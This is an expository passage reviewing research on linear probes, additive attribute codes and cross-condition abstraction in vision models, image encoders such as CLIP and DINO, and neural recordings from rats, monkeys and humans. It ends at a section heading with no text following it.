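Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026, *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*) tested whether a direction learned from some objects can change a model's answers about others. They fitted probes for six colours in three models that answer questions about pictures, using drawings of simple shapes such as stars and hearts. They then used the probes' weights to alter the models' activity for photographs of real objects, for example by replacing the "red" part of a rose's representation with "blue", and asked the models what colour each object was. For comparison, they repeated the test with directions computed from the average activity for each colour.

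| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on new drawings | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Colour changed in photographs, probe direction | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour changed in photographs, average direction | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Shape changed in photographs, average direction | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

The success of the average directions is good evidence that the models use the same colour code for drawings and real objects. The real objects were new to the procedure that found the directions, though the models had probably seen many roses in training. Shape extended to real objects much less well, perhaps because a drawn square has little in common with a real object's shape.

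The failure of the probe directions is harder to interpret. The high accuracies were measured on drawings, so the probes may also have been poor at reading colours in photographs. The probes were not purely linear, since each used the same weights to choose which parts of the picture to attend to and to detect the colour. The size of each change depended on how strongly the original state pointed along the probe's direction, so some changes may have been too small.

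De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (*Decoder-as-a-Probe*, 2026) withheld attributes instead of objects. A probe fitted on four colours cannot identify a fifth, so they calculated directions from the model itself. They asked the model, for example, which word best describes an object's colour, and measured how small changes in the picture's representation would affect the score of each possible answer. Because "pink" is in the model's vocabulary, this gives a direction for pink even if none of the pictures used in the calculation shows a pink object.

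Changing the model's answer to a withheld attribute succeeded in 25% of attempts for colours, 35% for activities and 42% for both materials and shapes, compared with 80% to 86% for the attributes used in the calculation. The directions therefore extend to new attributes, but much less reliably. De Senneville and colleagues also measured side effects. At a strength that changed the intended attribute 40% of the time, their method changed the model's name for the object in 8.7% of cases, compared with 10.9% for a trained linear probe.

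Neither study used objects that the model had never seen. Lei and colleagues' new objects would suit such a test and could also help explain why accuracy on them dropped. If a probe fitted on the trained cars recognised a new car but the network failed to match it, the category would be available but the network would not be using it correctly. To test that explanation, researchers could move the new car's state towards the average for trained cars and check whether the network then outputs "match".

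## Pretrained image models tested on unseen combinations of attributes

Savietto and colleagues found that large models use the same colour code for drawings and real objects. Their result doesn't show how many attributes such models code in a shared way, or how completely. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested many pretrained image models on picture sets that contain every combination of several attributes. They trained probes on some combinations and tested them on others, as O'Reilly and colleagues did. They also proved a theorem about how a layer must arrange its object representations for linear probes to pass this test reliably.

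The experiments used three families of encoders, which turn a picture into a single vector called its embedding. CLIP trains an image encoder together with a text encoder on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. SigLIP does the same with a different training loss. DINO trains on pictures without captions or labels. The versions tested ranged from about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

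### One probe for each attribute

The main experiments used three image sets, each with exactly one picture per combination.

| Image set | What the pictures show | Attributes (number of values) | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat shapes | Colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal and vertical position (10 each) | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robotic finger | Colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal and vertical position (10 each) | 64,800 |
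| PUG-Animal | Realistic computer-generated animals | Animal (68), background (64), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 |

Uselis and colleagues trained one linear probe per attribute on 10% of the combinations and tested it on a different 10%. For dSprites, they trained six probes on 18,000 pictures each and averaged the probes' accuracies to get the overall score.

Many of the test combinations are less novel than "unseen" suggests, because a combination counts as unseen if no training picture matches it in every attribute. For example, dSprites has 6,000 pictures of blue hearts, and a random 10% training sample would include about 600 of them. A probe tested on one blue heart would have trained on hundreds of others with different sizes and positions. The same is true of every pair of values in dSprites and MPI3D. O'Reilly and colleagues used a harder test, in which the two patterns in a withheld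 object never occurred together in training. PUG-Animal comes closer to this because only nine pictures show a given animal against a given background. With a random 10% training sample, about 43% of the test pictures would pair an animal with a background it never had in training.

### Linear factorisation and the R² score

A code has linear factorisation if each object's embedding is the sum of one vector for each of its attributes:

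$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}.$$

Here $c$ lists the values of an object's $k$ attributes, $z_c$ is the object's embedding, and $u_{i,c_i}$ is the vector for the object's value of attribute $i$. If dSprites embeddings followed this formula exactly, 49 vectors would be enough to build all 180,000 of them. Changing a heart from blue to red would add the same vector to its embedding as changing a square from blue to red, so colour would have the highest possible abstraction score.

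To estimate the vectors, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average embedding from all the others, then averaged the results for every picture that shares a value. They measured the fit by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \lVert z_c - \sum_i u_{i,c_i} \rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert z_c \rVert^2},$$

where $z_c$ now stands for the embedding after this subtraction. A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce every embedding perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average embedding. In the constructed example, code B scores 1. Code A, which has a separate unit for each of the hundred objects, scores only 18/99, or about 0.18.

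Before calculating the score, the researchers projected the embeddings onto the directions that the probes use, since an encoder may represent much more about a picture than the labelled attributes. They then whitened the result, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction, because otherwise a single strong attribute can hide the absence of the rest. In one of their artificial examples, the embeddings contained nothing about the second of two attributes, yet the score was 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 afterwards. A whitened score is an average over directions, so a value near 0.5 could mean that the formula fits every direction moderately well, or that it fits half of them perfectly and the other half not at all.

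The projection can also make a code look more additive than it is. If the probes were trained on all hundred objects of code A, the directions they use would contain only the additive part of the code, and the score would rise from 0.18 to 1. Training on 10% of the combinations makes this much less of a problem. As Uselis and colleagues increased that share, the score rose and levelled off, then made its largest jump only when the probes were trained on nearly all the combinations.

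### Why reliable transfer requires this arrangement

The theorem concerns $k$ attributes with two values each, which makes $2^k$ objects. The encoder stays fixed, and each attribute gets a linear probe trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The theorem has two versions. In the first, the training set can be any $2^{k-1}+1$ objects, one more than half of the total. In the second, it can be any object together with the $k$ objects that differ from it in a single attribute.

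Uselis and colleagues then make two demands. A probe trained on any permitted set must label all $2^k$ objects correctly, and probes trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every input. They call the second demand stability. If both hold, the code must have linear factorisation, and the steps for different attributes must be at right angles:

$$(u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \cdot (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

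With two attributes, both versions permit any three of the four objects, and the theorem says that the four embeddings must form a rectangle.

Even when the embeddings form a parallelogram, a probe can misclassify the withheld combination. Suppose a blue circle has the embedding (0, 0), changing a circle to a square adds (2, 0), and changing blue to red adds (2, 1). This code has perfect linear factorisation, and a flat boundary can separate all the circles from all the squares. We withhold the red circle, which is at (2, 1), and train a shape probe on the other three objects. Gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the vertical line halfway between the blue circle at (0, 0) and the blue square at (2, 0). The red circle is on the squares' side of this line, so the probe labels it a square. If changing blue to red had instead added (0, 1), which is at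 right angles to the shape change, the probe would have labelled the red circle correctly. Code B passed the test in the constructed example partly because its centre and side patterns used separate units, which put their directions at right angles.

The proof also relies on the widest margin. We can train the colour probe on one object and those that differ from it in one attribute. Exactly one object in this set has the other colour. The widest margin always touches at least one example of each class, so it must touch this one. We can scale the scores so that examples on the margin score 1 or −1. Every object is the only one of its colour in some permitted set, and stability means that all these sets give the same probe. The colour probe therefore scores every object at exactly 1 or −1, and no other attribute affects the score.

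The weights of a widest-margin probe point along the shortest line between the two classes. One end of this line is the single object of the other colour. By comparing the training sets centred on two objects that differ only in colour, Uselis and colleagues show that the other end must be the single object's twin, the object identical except for colour, and not some other point between the remaining objects. The step between twins is then $2w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ for every pair, where $w$ is the colour probe's weight vector, which gives linear factorisation. Changing the shape doesn't affect the colour score, so the step for shape must be at right angles to $w$, and therefore to the step for colour.

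The converse holds in the same setting. If the code has linear factorisation and the steps are at right angles, two objects with different values of an attribute are never closer together than twins are. Every permitted training set contains a pair of twins for each attribute. In the first version, this is because the objects form $2^{k-1}$ such pairs for each attribute, so a set of more than $2^{k-1}$ objects must include both members of at least one pair. All permitted sets therefore lead to the same boundary, which is correct for every object.

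The result depends heavily on stability, a stricter condition than accuracy. In some of the paper's examples, probes label every combination correctly although $R^2$ is between 0.32 and 0.83. An accurate probe therefore does not prove that a code has linear factorisation, and the claim in the paper's title about what generalisation "requires" holds only for the strict kind of generalisation that the paper defines. The experiments also go beyond the theorem's conditions, since most of the attributes have more than two values and the probes were trained on far fewer than half of the combinations.

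Uselis and colleagues also proved that correct linear probes for $k$ attributes need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each attribute has. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, which is too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued attributes. The encoders they tested have between 384 and 1,280 dimensions, so this limit did not affect the experiments. The encoders still often use few dimensions for an attribute. For the six sizes in dSprites, one dimension captures at least 95% of the variation among the vectors.

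### The scores of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

The pretrained encoders had $R^2$ scores of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a version of CLIP with random weights. The ranges overlap because scores varied by image set, but the pretrained models scored higher on every set. Scores were similar across the families. In two of the models, Uselis and colleagues also examined the part of the representations that the sums didn't explain. It was spread over many directions, with no second simple pattern.

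The untrained encoder matters because some of this structure comes from the pictures themselves. An encoder that gave every picture an unrelated random vector would score close to 0. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested linear probes on an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, using pictures of large letters built from copies of a small letter. The probes identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. On another image set, they read colour perfectly. Training the network to classify one attribute made that attribute easier to read, but made the others harder to read than before training.

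Uselis and colleagues used a single untrained architecture as their baseline. For the DINO models, an untrained DINO model of each size would have been a fairer baseline.

The directions of different attributes were also closer to perpendicular in the pretrained models. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.09 to 0.12 (roughly 84 degrees), compared with 0.32 (roughly 71 degrees) in the untrained encoder. Directions for values of the same attribute had an average cosine of about 0.54. The attributes in the pretrained models still overlap more than random directions would, since random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.03.

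On all three image sets, encoders with higher $R^2$ scores also had more accurate probes on unseen combinations, and the untrained encoder was worst on both measures. The relationship held when the probes trained on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum. This is consistent with linear factorisation helping probes to transfer, but doesn't show that it does, because a better encoder may just have less noise, which would improve both measures.

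The two measures are also not fully independent, because the same probes determine the accuracy and the directions used to calculate $R^2$. Uselis and colleagues also ran a test that didn't require fitting probes. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn phrases such as "a picture of a small object" into vectors, and used each vector as the weights of a linear probe. They found the same relationship on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a collection of pictures described by an adjective and a noun.

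Linear factorisation describes single objects well but would not be enough for scenes with several. If a scene's embedding were only the sum of its attributes, a red square beside a blue circle would have the same embedding as a blue square beside a red circle. Encoders could avoid this by keeping each object's attributes in a separate part of the network. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, looked for this separation in CLIP, DINO and other models, using photographs of everyday scenes. They fitted linear probes to the vectors for the image patches that one object covers. The probes could also identify another object in the scene far more often than by chance, so the separation is incomplete.

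### What the encoders saw in pretraining

The main objection to these results is that the combinations were withheld only from the probes. The encoders' pretraining data may include many blue hearts. As in the constructed example, such a test shows how a code is organised, but not whether the encoder can extend it to a combination it has never seen.

Uselis and colleagues reply that PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO came out after the CLIP models and contain many unnatural combinations, which are unlikely to appear in web captions. This argument is reasonable for the original CLIP, released in 2021, but weaker for later models such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, which came out in 2025, two years after PUG-Animal. It also doesn't apply to dSprites and MPI3D, which date from 2017 and 2019, before CLIP. Even if an encoder wasn't trained on the pictures in a test set, it may have been trained on other pictures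 with the same combinations.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures used to train some versions of CLIP. Most possible pairs never occurred, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or missing. Researchers could use counts like these to choose test combinations that are probably new to an encoder, although captions often leave out things that the pictures show. Training the encoder from scratch is more reliable, because researchers can control what it sees.

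### Encoders trained with combinations withheld

Early experiments of this kind tested whether disentangled codes, in which each number tracks a single attribute such as size, generalise better. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) studied variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers and redraw it from them. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, reports that highly disentangled networks coped when training lacked a single combination of all the attributes, but failed when it lacked every picture with certain values of a few attributes, such as every heart on the right-hand side. The random split in the CLIP experiments resembles the easier condition, because it almost never removes every picture with a given pair of values from dSprites or MPI3D.

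Montero and colleagues got the same result when they gave the drawing half of the network perfectly disentangled numbers as input, so a network can fail to draw new combinations even from an ideal code. Reading attributes from such a code is a different task, which Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained a small network to predict the attributes from an ideal code, and it generalised almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. (This $R^2$ measures how well the network predicts the attributes, not how additive the code is.) The main difficulty in reading attributes is therefore getting an encoder to produce such a code for new combinations.

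Schott and colleagues compared 17 ways of training encoders, using more than 2,000 models. In one test, they removed a corner of the grid of attributes, leaving about 30% of the pictures for training, so that every value appeared in training but some combinations did not. Performance was much worse than with a random split of the same size, and the drop was largest on MPI3D's photographs. The models did better on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated rooms in which the floor, wall and object are mostly in the same places, so a network can read each attribute from a fixed spot. More disentangled codes tended to give better results (a correlation of 0.63), but networks trained directly to predict the attributes did better still.

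Schott and colleagues used small nonlinear networks to read the disentangled codes, so most of these tests don't measure what a linear probe would find. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) used both linear and nonlinear classifiers on the codes of variational autoencoders. On new combinations of shape and size, accuracy was often no better than guessing, although the same models classified a random test set accurately. A classifier can therefore succeed on a random split, such as the one in the CLIP experiments, and still fail on new combinations.

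In 2025, Uselis and colleagues varied the number of combinations in training more systematically. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to name two attributes of each picture, such as a digit and its colour. The network's last layer is linear, so it works like a pair of linear probes trained only on the combinations the network has seen. With three values per attribute and two combinations for each value, accuracy was nearly perfect on trained combinations but fell by about 78% for unseen pairings of digit and colour. The drop was much smaller for other attributes, such as 3% for orientation in one set of shapes.

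Performance still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations when the network had four times as many training pictures. This is limited evidence about the effect of scale, because each attribute value occurred in only one combination. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, the network can get both labels right by looking only at the colour, and more pictures of the same kind cannot correct this.

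Training the network on a larger share of the combinations did help, as the table shows. The second column gives the results of a linear probe that read the attributes from the network's last hidden layer and was trained on all the combinations, including those withheld from the network.

| Combinations in training | Probe trained on all combinations | Network's own accuracy on unseen combinations |
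|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most image sets |

In the middle row, the hidden layer contains both attributes of every object, but the network's output layer often misclassifies unseen combinations because their attributes are coded in somewhat different directions. The code became strongly additive, with an $R^2$ above 0.8, only with more than 75% of the combinations. This score isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 to 0.6 of CLIP and the other pretrained encoders, because the 2025 paper does not describe any whitening. Uselis and colleagues also chose the stage of training at which each network did best on the test combinations, to give the networks every advantage, so the failures are more convincing than the exact levels of success.

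A probe would need far fewer training combinations if the network's code were additive. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough to find a linear classifier that works on all the others, provided that the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent. In the constructed example with a hundred objects, twenty well-chosen ones could replace the ninety. Three objects were not enough in the parallelogram example, but this is consistent with the proof. Uselis and colleagues work out the vector for each value and build a classifier from those vectors, whereas ordinary gradient descent may find a different boundary.

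They applied this method to pretrained encoders, using only two combinations per value, so most pairs of values were new to the classifier. Accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 90% for some attributes in every image set. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 did best on shape and orientation, but no model was accurate on everything. When they instead fitted several probes, including nonlinear ones, and used the best, all the pretrained models beat the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. However, all the pretrained models still improved as the probes trained on more combinations.

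So the pretrained encoders are partly additive even though web data covers far less than 75% of possible combinations. One explanation is that natural pictures vary in many more than two attributes. In experiments with artificial data for the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues found that additive codes with directions at right angles emerged more strongly as the number of attributes grew. Another explanation is that the encoders had seen many of the combinations used in the tests. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove every picture of certain pairs of attributes from a set of captioned pictures, train a CLIP model on the rest, and then probe it for those pairs.

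## Reading one property across changes in another: a measure of abstraction

The probes for CLIP and DINO were trained on random samples of combinations, so their training data included most colours in many shapes and positions. A harder test is to fit a probe while one property, such as viewpoint or colour, stays fixed, and then test it after that property changes. Probes fitted to recordings from rat visual cortex can do much worse on this test.

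### Learning a boundary from one view

In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded 771 units (single neurons or small clusters of neurons) in 26 anaesthetised rats. The units were in the primary visual cortex (V1) and three areas beside it, LM, LI and LL. The rats saw ten objects at different positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels.

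The researchers fitted linear probes to tell two objects apart. For separability, they trained each probe on responses to every view of both objects and tested it on other responses to the same views. For generalisation, they trained it on one view of each object and tested it on the remaining views. With 96 units, accuracy on the separability test was about 76% in LL, 68% in LI, 66% in V1 and 59% in LM. On the generalisation test, it approached 60% in LL and was barely above the 50% expected by chance in the other three areas.

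An example with two units shows how a probe can pass the separability test but fail on views left out of its training. Suppose a cup has activity (0, 0) from the front and (0, 2) from the side, while a shoe has (1, 1) from the front and (1, −1) from the side. The first unit separates the objects in every view. But from the front the shoe has higher activity on both units, so a probe trained only on front views uses both and places its boundary where the two activities add up to 1. It then labels the side view of the cup a shoe, because 0 + 2 is more than 1, and the side view of the shoe a cup, because 1 − 1 is less than 1. If it had been trained on all the views, the probe would have learned to rely on the first unit.

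Brightness could have distorted the rat results, because V1 units respond strongly to the amount of light, and some objects were brighter than others in nearly every view. Tafazoli and colleagues therefore compared only objects of similar brightness, which left three pairs. When they relaxed this rule to include 23 pairs, V1 did as well as LI, but LL was still the best area on both tests.

They also checked whether the probes could have passed the separability test by memorising views. They split the views of each pair of objects into two arbitrary groups, each with half the views of each object, and fitted probes to tell the groups apart. Accuracy was barely above chance. In a noiseless layer of 96 units, a linear boundary could fit any grouping of so few views, so noise in the responses must have removed most of the probes' ability to memorise. The 76% in LL therefore reflects how the area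 represents objects. It is evidence of invariance, but not of a code that different objects share, because the test views came from the same objects as the training views.

### Cross-condition generalisation and the parallelism score

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) extended the generalisation test to properties that an animal cannot see. Two monkeys learned to respond to four pictures by holding or releasing a button, and for some pictures the correct response earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the task switched without warning between two sets of rules, called contexts, and the correct response to every picture changed. Once the monkeys had seen at least one picture under the new rules, they responded correctly more often than chance to pictures they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had evidently learned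 that the rules change together.

Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions. Researchers would usually test whether a brain area represents the context by fitting a probe on some trials from all eight conditions and testing it on other trials from the same eight. To measure cross-condition generalisation, Bernardi and colleagues instead fitted the probe on three conditions from each context and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged the accuracy over all the ways of choosing the training conditions, and called a property abstract if this average was significantly higher than it would be if the eight conditions had random positions in the activity space. If an area represented each condition by an unrelated pattern, like code A in the constructed example, a probe could be accurate on the usual test but would be at chance on this one.

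Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral area. On the usual test, probes read the context with about 90% accuracy from the anterior cingulate around the time a picture appeared, and from the dorsolateral area just afterwards. Cross-condition generalisation was about 80% in the anterior cingulate but at chance in the dorsolateral area. The two areas therefore scored nearly the same on the usual test even though they represented the context very differently.

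There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. On the usual test, probes could read most of these groupings from all three areas, including groupings with no meaning in the task. The average accuracy over all 35 was 70% to 75% before the picture appeared and 88% to 89% afterwards. Only a few groupings were abstract, mainly context, reward and the monkey's action. These areas seem to combine a shared code with information specific to each condition, as the joined code does in the constructed example.

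The monkeys' mistakes provide some evidence that the shared part matters for behaviour. When a monkey was about to make a mistake, cross-condition generalisation for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than on correct trials. Accuracy on the usual test also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but this change was not statistically significant and its uncertainty was about three times as large. The data therefore don't show that mistakes affect one measure more than the other, or that the arrangement of the code matters more than whether the information is there.

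The test conditions were new only to the probe, since the monkeys had experienced all eight many times before the recordings began. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that monkeys developed a code for context that was shared across sets of stimuli as they learned. At first, the neurons that distinguished two contexts with one set of stimuli tended not to distinguish them with another set (a correlation of −0.15). By the end of learning, the correlation had risen to 0.37, and a probe fitted on one set could decode the context with the other.

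Bernardi and colleagues also defined a parallelism score, which requires no probe. To calculate it for context, we pair each of the four conditions in one context with a condition in the other and take the vector between the average activities of each pair. The score is the average cosine of the angles between these four vectors. Bernardi and colleagues use the highest score from the 24 possible pairings. This choice inflates the result, so they compare it with scores from shuffled data.

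A high parallelism score usually goes with good cross-condition generalisation, but doesn't guarantee it. The two test conditions may be so close together that noise mixes them up, even if the step between them points the right way. Noise that is larger in some directions than others can also turn the probe's weights away from the step. A probe can fail even when the steps are exactly parallel, as in the parallelogram example from the previous section.

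The same measures can show how training affects a network. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were greater than 4. Probes on the last hidden layer could read all 35 groupings of the digits on the usual test, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two groupings that the network had to report showed significant cross-condition generalisation. For example, a probe fitted to tell 1, 3 and 5 from 2, 4 and 6 could also tell 7 from 8. The network had learned from labelled examples of 7 and 8, so this is evidence about how it organised familiar digits. It also suggests that the training task largely determines which properties become abstract.

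### The abstraction score and the error of a transferred probe

Yang and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of how this happens, using squares and circles that are red or blue. Their abstraction score for shape, introduced earlier, is the cosine between the average step from circle to square among red objects, $u_{\text{red}}$, and the same step among blue ones, $u_{\text{blue}}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}} \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}.$$

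With only four conditions and a fixed pairing, this is the same as the parallelism score. The theory connects it to the accuracy of a probe. Suppose a shape probe uses $u_{\text{red}}$ as its weights, scaled to length 1, and we test it on blue objects. We first subtract the midpoint between the average blue square and the average blue circle, which leaves these averages at $u_{\text{blue}}/2$ and $-u_{\text{blue}}/2$. Along the probe's direction, they lie at a distance of $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert \alpha/2$ on either side of the boundary. The probe makes an error when noise carries an object across. If the noise in the probe's scores follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error rate is

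$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert\,\alpha}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

For example, suppose $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert / 2\sigma = 2$. If the two directions are parallel ($\alpha = 1$), the probe misclassifies about 2% of blue objects. The error rises to about 16% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 50% (chance) at $\alpha = 0$, and 84% at $\alpha = -0.5$. Comparing the step from cup to shoe across the two views also gives a negative score, about −0.45.

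Probes of brain activity can also score below chance. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 hippocampal neurons while people played a game in which they chased prey around a screen. A probe fitted to read whether the player's own marker was on the left or the right was 73% accurate when tested on the position of the prey the player was chasing, and 32% accurate for the other prey. Both results were very unlikely to arise by chance. Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the code for the other prey uses a related direction with its sign reversed. Another part of the brain could use that relationship only if it reversed the probe's answer for the other prey.

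The error formula also assumes that we subtract the midpoint of the blue objects, whereas an ordinary probe keeps the constant it learned from the red ones. Suppose that changing the colour from red to blue also shifts all the activity by $2\sigma$ in the "square" direction. In our example, the average blue circle then lies on the boundary. The probe gets half of the blue circles wrong and almost none of the blue squares, so its error is 25%, although $\alpha$ is still 1. If squares and circles are equally common, the midpoint is the average of all the blue objects, so we can correct for the shift without shape labels.

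For a single object, the best score for transferring a probe is 1, but a lower score can be better when a population of neurons has to represent two objects at once. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, recorded 929 neurons in five brain areas that respond to reward, while monkeys chose between gambles on the left and right of a screen. If a gamble's value had exactly the same direction on both sides, the activity for two gambles together would reveal the sum of their values but not which side had the better one. If the directions were at right angles, the two values could be told apart, but whatever the monkey learned about values on the left would be useless on the right. In four of the five areas, the alignment between the directions was significantly above zero but less than perfect. In the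 fifth, the posterior cingulate, it was not significantly above zero. When the monkeys chose the worse gamble, the activity looked as if the two values had swapped sides.

### How training changes abstraction

To describe training, it helps to divide the average activity for each kind of object into four parts:

$$\mu_{s,c} = r_0 + s\,r_S + c\,r_C + sc\,r_{SC}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and $c$ is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The vector $r_S$ is the effect of shape, $r_C$ is the effect of colour, and $r_{SC}$ is the interaction, the part that depends on the combination. Half the step from circle to square is then $r_S + r_{SC}$ for red objects and $r_S - r_{SC}$ for blue ones. If the shape and interaction vectors are at right angles, as Yang and colleagues assume, the abstraction score is

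$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert r_{SC} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_S \rVert^2}.$$

A linearly factorised code has no interaction, so $\nu = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. In a code with a separate unit for each combination, the shape part and the interaction are equally strong, so $\nu = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$.

The theory begins with a network that has one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. We can calculate $\nu$ for the inputs ($\nu_x$) and for the outputs that the network learns to produce ($\nu_y$). After unlimited training, the abstraction of the hidden layer is

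$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, which correspond to an abstraction of 0.44 in the inputs and 0.85 in the target outputs. The formula gives a final abstraction of 0.70 for the hidden layer. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, the targets contain no interaction, so $\nu_y = 0$ and the hidden layer becomes perfectly abstract whatever the inputs. The digit network fits this case because it had separate outputs for its two properties.

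Giving each of the four combinations its own output has the opposite effect. In this case $\nu_y = 1$, and for the same inputs the final abstraction is 0.23, lower than that of the inputs. A network can therefore learn such a task perfectly while its code becomes more item-specific.

The square root in the formula comes from the way the parts grow during training. If $\lambda$ is the strength of one part in the hidden layer (proportional to its squared length), its growth rate is proportional to

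$$\frac{\lambda\,\lambda_x\lambda_y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and targets. The constant $\gamma$ is larger when training penalises large output weights less. While $\lambda$ is small, each part grows exponentially at a rate set by $\lambda_x\lambda_y$. In our example, the interaction's rate is only about 3% of the shape part's rate ($0.39 \times 0.08$), so shape soon becomes much stronger and $\alpha$ comes close to 1. Once a part is strong, the denominator slows its growth, and its strength increases only in proportion to $\sqrt{\lambda_x\lambda_y t}$, where $t$ is the training time. The interaction then catches up until it has about 18% of the strength of the shape part, which corresponds to the final score of 0.70.

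The size of the network's initial weights therefore affects how abstract the code becomes during training, but not how abstract it is at the end. With very small initial weights, the interaction takes a long time to grow from near zero, and $\alpha$ stays near 1 for a period that lengthens as the initial weights shrink. A training run could easily end before $\alpha$ begins to decline. With very large initial weights, $\alpha$ never rises noticeably above its final value. These results require $\nu_x\nu_y$ to be less than 1 and the initial abstraction to be lower than the final abstraction.

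Adding layers brings the final abstraction closer to that of the targets. With $L$ hidden layers, the $\nu$ of the last one approaches $\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$ if all layers contribute equally to the growth of each part. In our example, going from one hidden layer to four raises the final abstraction from 0.70 to 0.80, and it approaches 0.85 in very deep networks. But if the network gives each combination its own label, going from one layer to four lowers the final abstraction from 0.23 to 0.09. Within a single network, abstraction changes steadily across layers from its value in the inputs to its value in the last hidden layer.

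To get these exact solutions, Yang and colleagues also assumed that the output weights are always the best possible for the current hidden layer. They compared this with ordinary training, in which both sets of weights learn at the same speed. The abstraction scores differed early in training but were close later.

### Why nonlinear functions weaken it

The nonlinear function in each unit can make a shared code item-specific. Suppose four units receive the inputs $s+c$, $s-c$, $c-s$ and $-s-c$, where $s$ is 1 for a square and $-1$ for a circle, and $c$ is 1 for red and $-1$ for blue. Changing a circle to a square alters these inputs in the same way for red and blue objects, so $\alpha = 1$. If each unit then applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, a red square activates only the first unit, a blue square the second, a red circle the third and a blue circle the fourth. Changing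 a circle to a square now affects different units for red and blue objects, so $\alpha$ drops to 0.

This example is extreme because the inputs match the four combinations exactly. Yang and colleagues studied very wide layers in which each unit receives a different random mixture of the parts. They proved that ReLU, its "leaky" variants and a smooth S-shaped function can never increase the size of $\alpha$, and generally reduce it. For ReLU, their formula gives a drop from 1 to 0.47 when shape and colour are equally strong and nothing else varies. The next layer's weights can then make the code more abstract again, so abstraction can still rise across the whole network.

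The activation function also affects the result of training. Networks with the S-shaped function roughly follow the law for linear networks. In ReLU networks, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Even if the targets contain no interaction, a ReLU network becomes perfectly abstract only if the interaction in its inputs is no stronger than the shape part. Yang and colleagues derived this threshold for the case where shape and colour are equally strong.

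The theory covers only two properties with two values each, and its exact solutions apply only to linear networks. The nonlinear results are for networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, and Yang and colleagues say that deep nonlinear networks are difficult to include. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the theory's predictions hold for ordinary networks.

### Tests on ResNets, DINOv3 and Gemma 4

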